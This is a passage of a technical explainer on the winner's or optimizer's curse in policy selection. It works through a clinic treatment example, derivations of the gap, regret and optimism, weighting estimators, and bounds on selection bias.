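# Selection bias when the same samples choose a policy and score it

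## What does it mean to score a policy on the samples that chose it?

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as a treatment to each type of patient or an advertisement to each kind of visitor. People often choose a policy by collecting samples, calculating each candidate policy's average score on them, and keeping the candidate with the highest average. On new cases from the same source, the chosen policy will on average score lower than it did on the samples, even if the samples are representative and the arithmetic is correct. Economists call this form of selection bias the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

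### A clinic with two treatments

Suppose a clinic can give patients either of two treatments, A or B, and sorts the patients by age into three equally common types. Each type is a situation and each treatment is an action. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers within a month and 0 if not. A policy assigns one treatment to each type, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, including "A for everyone".

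Much of the research on this problem uses different terms. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls the situation a context and the whole set-up a contextual bandit. Its examples include choosing treatments in health care and choosing an advertisement for each visitor to a website, where the context might be the visitor's location and the reward might be the payment for a click.

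The clinic runs a trial on 60 patients, 20 of each type. Within each type, it gives A to ten patients chosen at random and B to the other ten. The last two columns of the table show the true recovery rates, which the clinic cannot see.

| Patient type | Recovered on A | Recovered on B | True rate, A | True rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 40 to 65 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
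| Over 65 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The expected reward of a policy, also called its value, is the average reward it would earn on new patients from the same source. For "A for everyone", that is the mean of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.45, or about 0.57. The policy's measured reward is the average calculated from the trial, which is the mean of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.60.

If the clinic had settled on "A for everyone" before the trial, the difference between 0.60 and 0.57 would be plain luck, as likely to run one way as the other. Over many repetitions of the trial, the recovery rate among ten randomly chosen patients of one type averages out to the true rate for that type. The measured reward is a mean of three such rates, so it averages out to the expected reward. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased. In symbols, write $V(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$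 and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its measured reward on $n$ samples, where sample $i$ has situation $x_i$ and would yield reward $r_i(a)$ under action $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\pi)\big]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(\pi(x_i))\big]=V(\pi).$$

The last step assumes that $\pi$ stays the same when the samples are redrawn, so it fails when the samples are used to choose $\pi$.

The clinic chooses the better-looking treatment in each row of the table, which is B for the under-40s and the middle group, and A for the over-65s. The measured reward of this policy is the mean of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.70. But if the under-40s had recovered on B at their true rate, six in ten, the clinic would have given them A, and B's lower figure would not have entered the reported score. B's figure for this group counts only in repetitions where it is higher than A's. Each of the eight policies,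 taken singly, still has an unbiased score, but the highest of the eight scores can be biased upward, because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) makes the same point about standard policy learning methods. These methods optimize an estimate that would be unbiased for any single candidate, but the resulting estimate for the chosen policy is optimistic. The usual precaution is to score the policy on held-out samples, which were not used to choose it.

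### The gap, regret and optimism over the best

"The clinic's result" could mean any of three numbers. The chosen policy has a measured reward of 0.70. Its expected reward is 0.55, the mean of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45. The best of the eight policies has an expected reward of 0.60. It gives A to the under-40s and otherwise matches the chosen policy.

The *gap* is the measured reward of the chosen policy minus its own expected reward, here 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. *Regret* is the expected reward of the best available policy minus that of the chosen one, here 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. *Optimism over the best* is the measured reward of the chosen policy minus the expected reward of the best available one, here 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. With $\hat\pi$ for the chosen policy and $\pi^*$ for the best available,

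$$\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{gap}}=\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi^*)}_{\text{optimism over the best}}+\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The term $V(\pi^*)$ cancels, so the identity holds in every trial. In any one trial, though, the measured reward can fall below the expected reward by chance. The gap is therefore defined as an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of policy.

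Suppose a clinic sees one type of patient, whose true recovery rates are 0.6 on treatment A and 0.5 on treatment B. It tries each treatment on two patients and picks the one with the higher measured rate, tossing a coin if they tie. Over all possible outcomes, the higher measured rate averages 0.74. The clinic picks A 57.5% of the time, so the expected reward of its choice averages 0.5575. The gap between these averages is 0.1825, of which 0.14 is optimism (0.74 minus the best true rate, 0.6) and 0.0425 is regret (0.6 minus 0.5575).

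Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive this identity in *Valuing Winners* for experiments that compare treatments. They call the gap the "selective" winner's curse and optimism over the best the "global" winner's curse. They say a policy-maker who must forecast the returns from the winning treatment cares about the gap, while someone who only wants to deploy the right treatment cares about regret. Regret depends on which treatment won, not on its score.

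Optimism can account for most of the gap between the winning score and the chosen policy's true performance. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared eight configurations of one language model, which differed in their prompts and in how much randomness they allowed in the answers. They treated each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro as its true accuracy. They then drew 64 of those questions at random, picked the configuration that scored highest on them, and repeated this 20,000 times. On average, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 percentage points (the optimism), and the chosen configuration's true accuracy fell short of the best by 0.44 points (the regret), for a gap of 3.53 points. When each configuration was instead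 scored on its own random draw of eight questions, optimism rose to 18.87 points and regret to 2.54, for a gap of 21.41.

Correcting one quantity may therefore do nothing for another. If the clinic learned that its score was 0.15 too high and subtracted that amount, its forecast would be right, but its under-40s would still be getting the worse treatment. Bastani and colleagues raise this as a limitation of methods that only correct the score. Conversely, if A and B were equally good for everyone, no choice could cause regret, and the whole gap would be optimism over the best.

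In published figures, "winner's curse" can mean either the gap or optimism over the best. For example, *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) measures the bias of the highest sample average relative to the best true mean. This is optimism over the best, which understates the gap by the amount of the regret.

### Complete rewards and logged data

In the language-model study, every configuration can answer every question, so each sample shows the reward of every action, and the measured reward of any policy is a simple average. A patient in the clinic receives only one treatment, so how the same patient would have done on the other is unknown. Records like the clinic's are called *logged data*. They contain situations, the actions that someone took under an earlier policy, and the rewards that followed. A new policy will often call for an action that the earlier one did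 not take, and the log does not contain the reward for that action.

Inverse propensity weighting gets round this by using only the cases in which the new policy agrees with the action in the log, and counting each of them more heavily the less likely that action was. Dudik, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, give the estimate as

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i\,\mathbb{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]}{p_i},$$

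where $a_i$ is the action in record $i$, $r_i$ the reward it earned, $p_i$ the probability with which the earlier policy took it, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two policies agree and 0 otherwise. For the clinic's chosen policy:

- 30 of the 60 patients received the treatment that the policy names for them, each with probability 1/2, and 21 of those 30 recovered.
- Each recovery counts 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2, so the estimate is (21 × 2) ÷ 60 = 0.70, the same figure as before.

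The formula is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance. With probability $p$, the log contains the action that the policy would choose, and the record contributes $r/p$. Otherwise the record contributes nothing, so the average contribution is $p \times r/p = r$. The earlier policy must have given every such action some chance, or the log would have no records of it to weight. Small probabilities also make the estimate vary more. If only one patient in twenty had received B, each recovery on B would count twenty times, and one chance recovery could change the result substantially.

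Weighting corrects for the mismatch between the old policy and the new one, but not for the bias from choosing the new policy on the same data used to score it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) lists two conditions under which the weighted estimate is unbiased: the analyst knows the treatment probabilities, and the policy is statistically independent of the data used to score it. The clinic meets the first condition exactly because it randomized the treatments itself. It fails the second, and its estimate of 0.70 is as inflated with weighting as with the simple average.

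In model-based evaluation, the analyst fits a model that predicts the reward of each action in each situation, and scores the policy with the predictions instead of observed rewards. This avoids the large weights, but errors in the model carry over into the score. A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and adds an inverse-propensity-weighted average of the model's errors on the actions in the log. For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the probabilities are right, and good predictions make it less variable than weighting alone.

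### Where the names come from

The idea of the winner's curse began in 1971, when Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every bidder, and the bidders' estimates of that worth are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overvalued, so estimates that are right on average across all tracts are too high on average for the tracts won. The formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this argument and extended it well beyond oil leases.

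Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes how Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in class. The students' guesses of the value averaged $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse: the winner may pay more than the prize is worth and lose money, or may make a smaller profit than expected. The milder form is the one that applies to policies. The clinic's new policy could well improve on its old practice and still fall short of 0.70.

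In an auction the estimates come from many bidders, but a single decision-maker with many options is in much the same position. Harrison and March (1984), writing about managerial decisions, called the result postdecision surprise and linked it to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave it the name that decision analysts now use. The paper showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased, because the selection itself causes the disappointment.

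Researchers keep rediscovering this idea, as van Hasselt notes. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) gives an example from its author's own work. "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" overlapped heavily with Smith and Winkler's article, came out a year later, and received three citations in the following two decades.

The clinic's 0.70 is too high because the clinic looked at eight scores and reported the largest. "Selection bias" also has an older and more common meaning, the bias of an unrepresentative sample. If the clinic had recruited only patients fit enough to travel, its recovery rates would be too high for patients in general. This could bias every policy's score, even that of a policy chosen years earlier, and recruiting more patients of the same kind would not help. The 60 patients in the example are a fair draw from the people the clinic treats, so its scores don't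 have this second kind of bias.

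## Why does the chosen action look better than it is?

When there is only one situation, choosing a policy means choosing a single action. The clinic's choice between treatments A and B is an example. It tried each treatment on two patients, and the true recovery rates were 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B.

Over all repetitions of that trial, A's measured rate averages 0.60, its true rate. It averages 0.76 over the repetitions in which the clinic picks A and 0.39 over the rest. B's measured rate averages 0.50 overall but 0.72 when the clinic picks B. A lucky run of patients raises a treatment's score and also makes the clinic more likely to pick it, so the winners' scores contain more good luck than bad.

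### A proof for any number of actions

Suppose there are $K$ actions. Write $\mu_a$ for the expected reward of action $a$ and $\hat\mu_a$ for its measured reward, and assume that each $\hat\mu_a$ is unbiased. Let $a^*$ be an action with the highest expected reward. The highest measured reward can never be lower than the measured reward of $a^*$, since $a^*$ is one of the candidates. Averaging over repetitions gives

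$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat\mu_a\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu_{a^*}\big]=\mu_{a^*}=\max_a \mu_a .$$

So optimism over the best is never negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, uses this to bound the gap between the winning score and the chosen action's expected reward. That reward is at most $\mu_{a^*}$, so the gap is at least as large as the optimism over the best. The argument does not require normal errors, independent errors or equal numbers of samples.

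Van Hasselt proves that the inequality becomes an equality exactly when every best action has the highest score (ties allowed) with probability one. Whenever a best action $a^*$ scores below the top, the maximum is strictly larger than $\hat\mu_{a^*}$, so if this has any chance of happening, their averages differ too. With only one best action, equality therefore requires that no other action ever scores higher. If two actions share the highest expected reward, the condition is stricter, because their scores must be equal in every sample. Van Hasselt notes that Smith and Winkler's earlier theorem did not cover several equally good options.

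Noisy scores rarely meet this condition. In the clinic's trial, for instance, B sometimes beats A.

### Three worthless options

Smith and Winkler illustrate the size of the effect with three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. All three estimates are negative only one time in eight, so seven times in eight the analyst recommends an option that looks profitable but has a true value of zero.

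A short calculation gives the 0.85:

- The difference between two of the errors is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so its absolute size averages $\sqrt2\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.13$.
- For any three numbers, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three pairwise distances. Here it averages $\tfrac32\times1.13\approx1.69$.
- The errors are symmetric around zero, so the highest averages half of that distance, 0.85, and the lowest averages −0.85.

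Regret is zero here, so the gap is also 0.85. The highest of $K$ errors is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Numerical integration gives the average highest error for any $K$. The results are in units of the standard deviation of one estimate, so doubling that standard deviation doubles the gap.

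| Number of options, $K$ | Average of the highest error | Upper bound, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

Each new option is another chance for a lucky error, but an extra option matters less when there are already many. Going from 10 options to 100 increases the overestimate about as much as going from 2 to 10.

The last column comes from an argument that also works when the errors depend on one another. Write $e_a$ for the error of option $a$ and take any $\lambda>0$. Because the exponential function is convex, and because the largest of several positive terms is at most their sum,

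$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_a e_a]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\max_a e_a}\big]\le\sum_a\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_a}\big]=K e^{\lambda^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ bounds the average by $\ln K/\lambda+\lambda/2$, which is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The bound has the right shape but is loose for the numbers of options people usually compare, and at $K=10$ it is 40% too high.

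### Two actions that are not equally good

Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as, in a sense, the worst possible case. With two actions, a simple formula shows how the bias changes as the gap between their true values grows. Let A be the better action, B the other, and $D=\mu_A-\mu_B$ the true lead of A. The choice depends only on the measured lead, $\hat D=\hat\mu_A-\hat\mu_B$. Suppose $\hat D$ is normally distributed with mean $D$ and standard deviation $t$.

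B wins when the measured lead is negative, which has probability $\Phi(-D/t)$, and each such choice costs $D$. Hence

$$\text{regret}=D\,\Phi(-D/t).$$

For optimism, note that the winning score equals A's score plus an extra amount, $-\hat D$, whenever B is ahead. A's score averages $\mu_A$, so optimism is the average of the extra amount. This is the mean of a normal variable whose negative values have been replaced by zero, for which the standard result is

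$$\text{optimism}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,-\hat D)\big]=t\,\varphi(D/t)-D\,\Phi(-D/t),$$

where $\varphi(z)=e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the standard normal density. Adding the two lines removes the $\Phi$ terms:

$$\text{gap}=t\,\varphi(D/t)=\frac{t}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-D^2/2t^2}.$$

The gap is largest at a tie, where it equals about $0.40\,t$. If the two errors are independent with standard deviation one, then $t=\sqrt2$ and the gap is about 0.56, matching the table. Berman and colleagues derive the tied case separately. Regret is zero at a tie, rises to a maximum of about $0.17\,t$ when the true lead is three quarters of $t$, and then falls. A score on held-out samples has no gap, but it still falls short of the best action's expected reward by the regret. This is the negative bias that van Hasselt proves for cross-validation.

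Averages of real rewards are only approximately normal, but the approximation is often good. For the clinic with two patients per treatment, $D=0.1$ and $t=0.495$. The formula gives a gap of 0.193 and a regret of 0.042, compared with exact values of 0.1825 and 0.0425.

The gap averages over both possible winners, and their scores need not be equally inflated. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, a paper on the design of experiments with several treatments, work out the bias for each winner under independent normal errors. If $s_a$ is the standard deviation of action $a$'s score, then in the trials that $a$ wins, its score is too high on average by

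$$\frac{s_a^2}{t}\cdot\frac{\varphi(D/t)}{\Pr(a\text{ wins})}.$$

Multiplying each action's average error when it wins by its probability of winning, then adding the two results, gives $t\,\varphi(D/t)$ again, because $s_A^2+s_B^2=t^2$. Suppose both scores have standard deviation one and A's true lead is 2. A wins 92% of the time, with a score that is on average 0.11 too high. B wins the other 8% of the time, with a score that is on average 1.32 too high. The winning score needs a much larger correction when the worse action wins, but an analyst who sees only the scores does not know whether that has happened.

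Smith and Winkler's article also simulated the same example, with three options whose true values are $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. It reported an "expected disappointment" of 0.05 at $\Delta=2$ and 0.22 at $\Delta=1$. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to a fault in their simulation model, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected these figures to 0.21 and 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The figure at $\Delta=0$ stayed at 0.85.

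The correction gives no cause for the error, but the two-action formula suggests one. At $\Delta=2$ the worst option is too far behind to matter much, and the other two have $D=2$ and $t=\sqrt2$. The formula gives 0.21 for the gap and 0.05 for optimism over the best. The original simulation seems to have compared the winning estimate with the value of the best option instead of the chosen one. This also explains why the figure for three equal options was right, since the two quantities differ only by regret, which is zero when the options are equal. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the old numbers.

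### What more samples do

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single reward, the same for both actions, and suppose each action has $n$ samples of its own. Each score then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and their difference has $t=\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\;e^{-nD^2/4\sigma^2}.$$

If the actions are tied, the exponential equals one at every sample size, so the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and four times the samples only halve it. If one action is better, the exponential eventually dominates how fast the gap shrinks, starting around $n=4\sigma^2/D^2$. For recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this is about 100 patients per treatment. The table gives the formula's results in percentage points.

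| Patients per treatment | Gap, rates 0.6 and 0.5 | Regret, rates 0.6 and 0.5 | Gap, both rates 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.4 |

Going from 100 patients to 400 divides the gap by more than 40 when A is better, but only by 2 when the treatments are equal. When they are equal (the last column), the gap is 56% of the standard deviation of one treatment's score however many patients the clinic recruits, so a large trial does not guarantee a small gap relative to the sampling error. The clinic doesn't know which column it is in, because that depends on the true rates.

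Requiring a clear win has the same effect on the gap as a true lead. *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints* (2026) considers trials that compare a high and a low dose of a drug. Each dose gets a utility score that combines benefit and harm, and the investigators pick the high dose only if its score leads by more than a threshold $\lambda$. When the two doses are equally good, the selection bias contains the factor $e^{-\lambda^2 n/4\sigma^2}$, which is the exponential above with $\lambda$ in place of $D$. The paper also examines the response rate, one component of the utility score. The bias in the response rate is proportional to its covariance with utility, so choosing on one measure also inflates others that are positively correlated with it.

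The gap between the chosen action's score and its true value also depends on how the samples are divided. Suppose two treatments both have a true recovery rate of 0.5, and a clinic has records of 90 patients on the old one and 10 on the new one. The difference between their observed recovery rates then has a standard deviation of $t=0.167$, and the chosen treatment's score is too high by 6.6 percentage points on average. Each treatment wins about half the time, but by Xu and colleagues' formula the new treatment's score is 12 points too high when it wins, while the old treatment's is 1.3 points too high when it wins. Nine tenths of the average gap therefore comes from trials that the new treatment wins. With 50 patients on each treatment, the average gap would be 4.0 points.

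With a fixed number of samples, adding actions increases the overestimate because the maximum is taken over more errors, and because each action gets fewer samples, which makes its error larger. If $N$ samples are divided equally among $K$ equally good actions, the overestimate is $c_K\,\sigma\sqrt{K/N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single sample and $c_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ standard normal errors. Van Hasselt simulated 100,000 visitors to a website that shows each of its advertisements equally often, where every advertisement has a true click rate of 50%. By this formula, the best measured click rate is too high by 0.8 percentage points with 10 advertisements, 4 points with 100, and 16 points with 1,000. In the simulation, the overestimate with 1,000 advertisements was more than 15 points. Most of the growth comes from having fewer visitors per advertisement.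 If each of the 1,000 advertisements had 10,000 visitors, as in the test with 10 advertisements, the overestimate would be only 1.6 points.

### Errors that all the actions share

In most of the examples so far, each action's score has its own independent error. In practice, scores often share part of their error. Smith and Winkler mention a study of alternative ways to develop an oil field, whose scores all depend on one estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every alternative looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others.

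Their simplest illustration has two options of equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount $h$:

- If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by $0.75h-0.25h=0.5h$ on average.
- If the errors always agree, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, and the average error of the winner is zero.
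- If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always high, and the winner is too high by $h$ every time.

In general, suppose each error is the sum of a common part $c$ and an individual part $u_a$. Then

$$\max_a(\mu_a+c+u_a)=c+\max_a(\mu_a+u_a).$$

The common part averages zero and doesn't affect which action wins, so the gap depends only on the individual parts. The two-action formula already accounts for this, because $t$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. If both scores have standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$, then $t=s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. At a tie, the gap is $0.80s$ for $\rho=-1$, $0.56s$ for independent errors ($\rho=0$), $0.40s$ for $\rho=0.5$ and $0.18s$ for $\rho=0.9$.

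Testing every action on the same cases is the usual way to give them similar errors, and it partly explains why the language-model configurations that Viakhirev and colleagues studied had a smaller gap when they all answered the same questions. These errors only partly cancel when the actions are compared, because one configuration may happen to be good at the questions drawn and another bad at them. The error they share also remains in the reported score. If the oil estimate in one study is 20% too high, the forecast for the chosen alternative is wrong by a similar amount, even though such errors average out across many studies.

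### How large the gap can be for any kind of error

Assuming normal errors is convenient, but real scores may be lopsided or take only a few values. Viakhirev and colleagues find the largest possible average of the highest error, given only the variances of the errors and how the errors depend on one another. For each kind of dependence, this maximum is a constant times $\sqrt W$, where $W$ is the sum of the error variances of all $K$ actions. The constants are sharp, meaning that no smaller one would hold for every set of errors of that kind. These maximums also bound the gap, because the chosen action's error cannot exceed the highest error.

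| Errors | Sharp constant | $K=2$ | $K=10$ | $K=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$ | 0.707 | 0.949 | 0.990 |
| No negative correlation between any two | $(K-1)/K$ | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Independent | $\sqrt{(K-1)/(2K)}$ | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Independent and identically distributed | $(K-1)/\sqrt{K(2K-1)}$ | 0.408 | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| *For comparison:* independent normal, equal variances | | 0.399 | 0.487 | 0.318 |

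The constant for arbitrary dependence dates from 1985, and the one for identically distributed errors from 1954. Viakhirev and colleagues proved the constants for the two cases in between and checked all the theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

The proof for arbitrary dependence starts from Samuelson's inequality, a fact about any list of $K$ numbers. The largest cannot exceed their mean by more than $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$ times the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. Applying this to the errors, with $\bar e$ for their mean in a given sample, and averaging over samples gives

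$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a e_a\big]\le\sqrt{\tfrac{K-1}{K}}\,\sqrt{W-K\,\mathbb{E}[\bar e^{\,2}]}.$$

Dropping the subtracted term gives the constant in the top row of the table. If no two errors are negatively correlated, the subtracted term is at least $W/K$, and the constant falls to $(K-1)/K$. An error common to all actions adds the same amount to $W$ as to $K\,\mathbb{E}[\bar e^{\,2}]$, so it cancels here too. This inequality doesn't distinguish independent errors from merely uncorrelated ones, so the bound for independent errors needs a different and much longer argument.

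The errors that reach these limits are rather artificial. If errors can depend on each other in any way, an example with ten actions is to give one action, chosen at random in each sample, an error of +9 and the other nine an error of −1. Each action's error averages zero and has standard deviation 3. If the actions are equally good, the winner's score is always 9 too high. With independent normal errors of the same standard deviation, it would be 4.6 too high on average. In the worst case for two independent errors, one action's score is exact and the other's is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. With more actions, one score is still exact, and the others have increasingly large overestimates with increasingly small probabilities.

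Independent, identically distributed errors have the lowest constant of the four, and errors with unequal variances can cause more overestimation for the same total variance. These results correct van Hasselt's paper, which treated independent, identically distributed errors as the worst case and the arbitrary-dependence bound as tight for them.

The worst case exceeds the normal case by an amount that depends mainly on the number of actions, $K$. For two to five actions, the constant is 2% to 15% above the normal value for identically distributed errors and 18% to 25% above it for independent errors. With 50 actions, the constant is 2.2 times the normal value for independent errors and 3.1 times for arbitrary dependence. The gap widens because $\sqrt W$ grows like $\sqrt K$ when each action adds the same variance, while the highest of $K$ normal errors grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln K}$.

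With 10 of Van Hasselt's advertisements, the independent constant limits the gap to 1.1 percentage points, and the actual gap is 0.8. With 1,000, the limit is 112 points, which is useless because a click rate cannot exceed 100%. The $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ bound, which also holds for averages of clicks, gives 19 points, close to the actual 16. It is tighter here because it uses the fact that an average of many independent clicks is very rarely far from its expectation, which the variance alone does not guarantee.

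## How does the gap grow with the number of situations a policy acts on?

The formulas so far describe a single choice between actions. A policy makes such a choice in every situation, such as for each of the clinic's three age groups, and its reward is the average over all of them. When the same samples choose the policy and score it, averaging doesn't remove the overestimate, because the errors in the score tend to be positive in every situation. If the policy is fixed in advance, errors in different directions cancel, so the average usually becomes more accurate as it includes more situations.

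### The gap as a sum of covariances

A policy acts on $k$ situations, numbered 1 to $k$. In situation $j$, action $a$ has expected reward $\mu_{ja}$, measured reward $\hat\mu_{ja}$, and error $e_{ja}=\hat\mu_{ja}-\mu_{ja}$. The variable $x_{ja}$ is 1 if the chosen policy takes action $a$ in situation $j$, and 0 otherwise. Summed over the situations, the policy's measured reward is $\sum_j\sum_a\hat\mu_{ja}x_{ja}$ and its expected reward is $\sum_j\sum_a\mu_{ja}x_{ja}$. The difference is $\sum_j\sum_a e_{ja}x_{ja}$, the sum of the errors on the actions the policy takes.

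The estimates are unbiased, so each error averages zero over repetitions. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance. Hence

$$\text{total gap}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_a\mathbb{E}[e_{ja}x_{ja}]=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_a\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_{ja},x_{ja}).$$

If the situations are equally common, dividing by $k$ gives the gap in the policy's average reward. In the small trial with two patients per treatment, the covariance is 0.0900 for treatment A and 0.0925 for B. Their sum is 0.1825, the gap found earlier by listing all the outcomes.

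The sum is simpler with two actions. Call one action the default, let $Z_j$ be the estimated advantage of the other action in situation $j$, and let $x_j$ be 1 where the policy departs from the default and 0 elsewhere. The score of the all-default policy is unbiased, so the whole gap comes from the departures and equals $\sum_j\operatorname{Cov}(Z_j,x_j)$. Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, start from the same sum of errors times decisions. They call its value in one data set the "in-sample optimism" and its average, which is the total gap, the "in-sample bias". Their "optimism" compares the policy's score with its own true reward, so it differs from optimism over the best.

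The derivation needs only additive rewards and unbiased estimates, so the decisions may depend on one another. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, modelled on a problem at the ride-sharing company Lyft, a platform divides a fixed budget among several kinds of coupon and several types of passenger. If the estimate for one type of passenger is high by chance, less money goes to the others. Every decision therefore depends on every estimate, but the identity still holds.

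Gupta and colleagues show that when the errors are independent, a negative covariance in one situation cannot offset a positive one in another. They prove that if one estimate improves while the others stay the same, a policy that optimizes the estimated total never chooses that item less. Each decision therefore moves in the same direction as its own estimate or not at all, so no covariance is negative.

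A covariance is zero if the decision does not respond to the error in the estimate. This is true of a decision made before anyone collected the samples, but it can also be true of one made from the samples. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider a researcher who measures many biomarkers, keeps the one that varies most between samples, and reports its mean. For normally distributed data, the mean and the variance of a sample are independent, so the reported mean has no bias even though the researcher used the same data to choose the biomarker. The reported mean would be biased if the researcher had instead kept the biomarker with the highest mean.

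### Many districts, two teaching methods

Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, describe a policy that acts in many situations. Each of two methods of teaching mathematics works better in some school districts. Researchers plan to test both methods in every district and then use the better one in each. They also want to forecast the national average test score under that plan.

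The problem is a decision tree with a chance node for the district (or "stratum"), then a choice of method, then a chance node for the students' scores. A tree with only chance nodes is easy to evaluate from samples because every step takes an average. Here, the choice of method puts a maximum between the two averages. Taking the higher of two sample means overestimates what the better method would achieve in a district, and the national figure is the average of these overestimates.

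Suppose that the researchers observe $n$ students per method in each district, that individual scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the two methods are equally good everywhere. By the two-action formula, each district contributes $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi n}$, so

$$\text{total gap}=k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi n}},\qquad\text{average gap}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

With a fixed number of samples per district, the total gap grows in proportion to the number of districts, but the average gap does not change. Rogard and colleagues simulated 20 districts with three observations per method. Testing 20,000 districts with the same number of observations per method would not change the size of the bias in the national forecast.

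The bias does depend on how much the districts differ. In Rogard and colleagues' model, each method's true mean varies from district to district with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$. If neither method is better on average nationally, their formula for the bias becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma^2/n}-\sigma_\theta}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and three observations, this is 0.163 when the districts are all alike and 0.044 when $\sigma_\theta=0.5$, because larger true differences make the better method easier to recognise. Rogard and colleagues measure bias against the best action in each district, so their bias is optimism over the best. The gap also includes regret, and when $\sigma_\theta=0.5$ it is 0.081, almost twice the 0.044 above.

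### Dividing the same samples more finely

Samples per situation often cannot stay fixed, because the analyst has a certain number $N$ of samples and decides how finely to sort them. Suppose there are two equally good actions, each sample shows the rewards of both, and each reward is an independent toss of a fair coin, worth 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5. The analyst divides $N=1{,}000$ samples evenly among $k$ situations and picks the better-looking action in each. The gap follows in four steps:

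- Each situation gets $n=N/k$ samples.
- A single coin toss has standard deviation 0.5, so the measured reward of one action in one situation has standard deviation $0.5/\sqrt n$.
- The difference between the two measured rewards has standard deviation $t=0.5\sqrt{2/n}$.
- At a tie the gap is $t/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which equals $0.5/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or $0.5\sqrt{k/(\pi N)}$.

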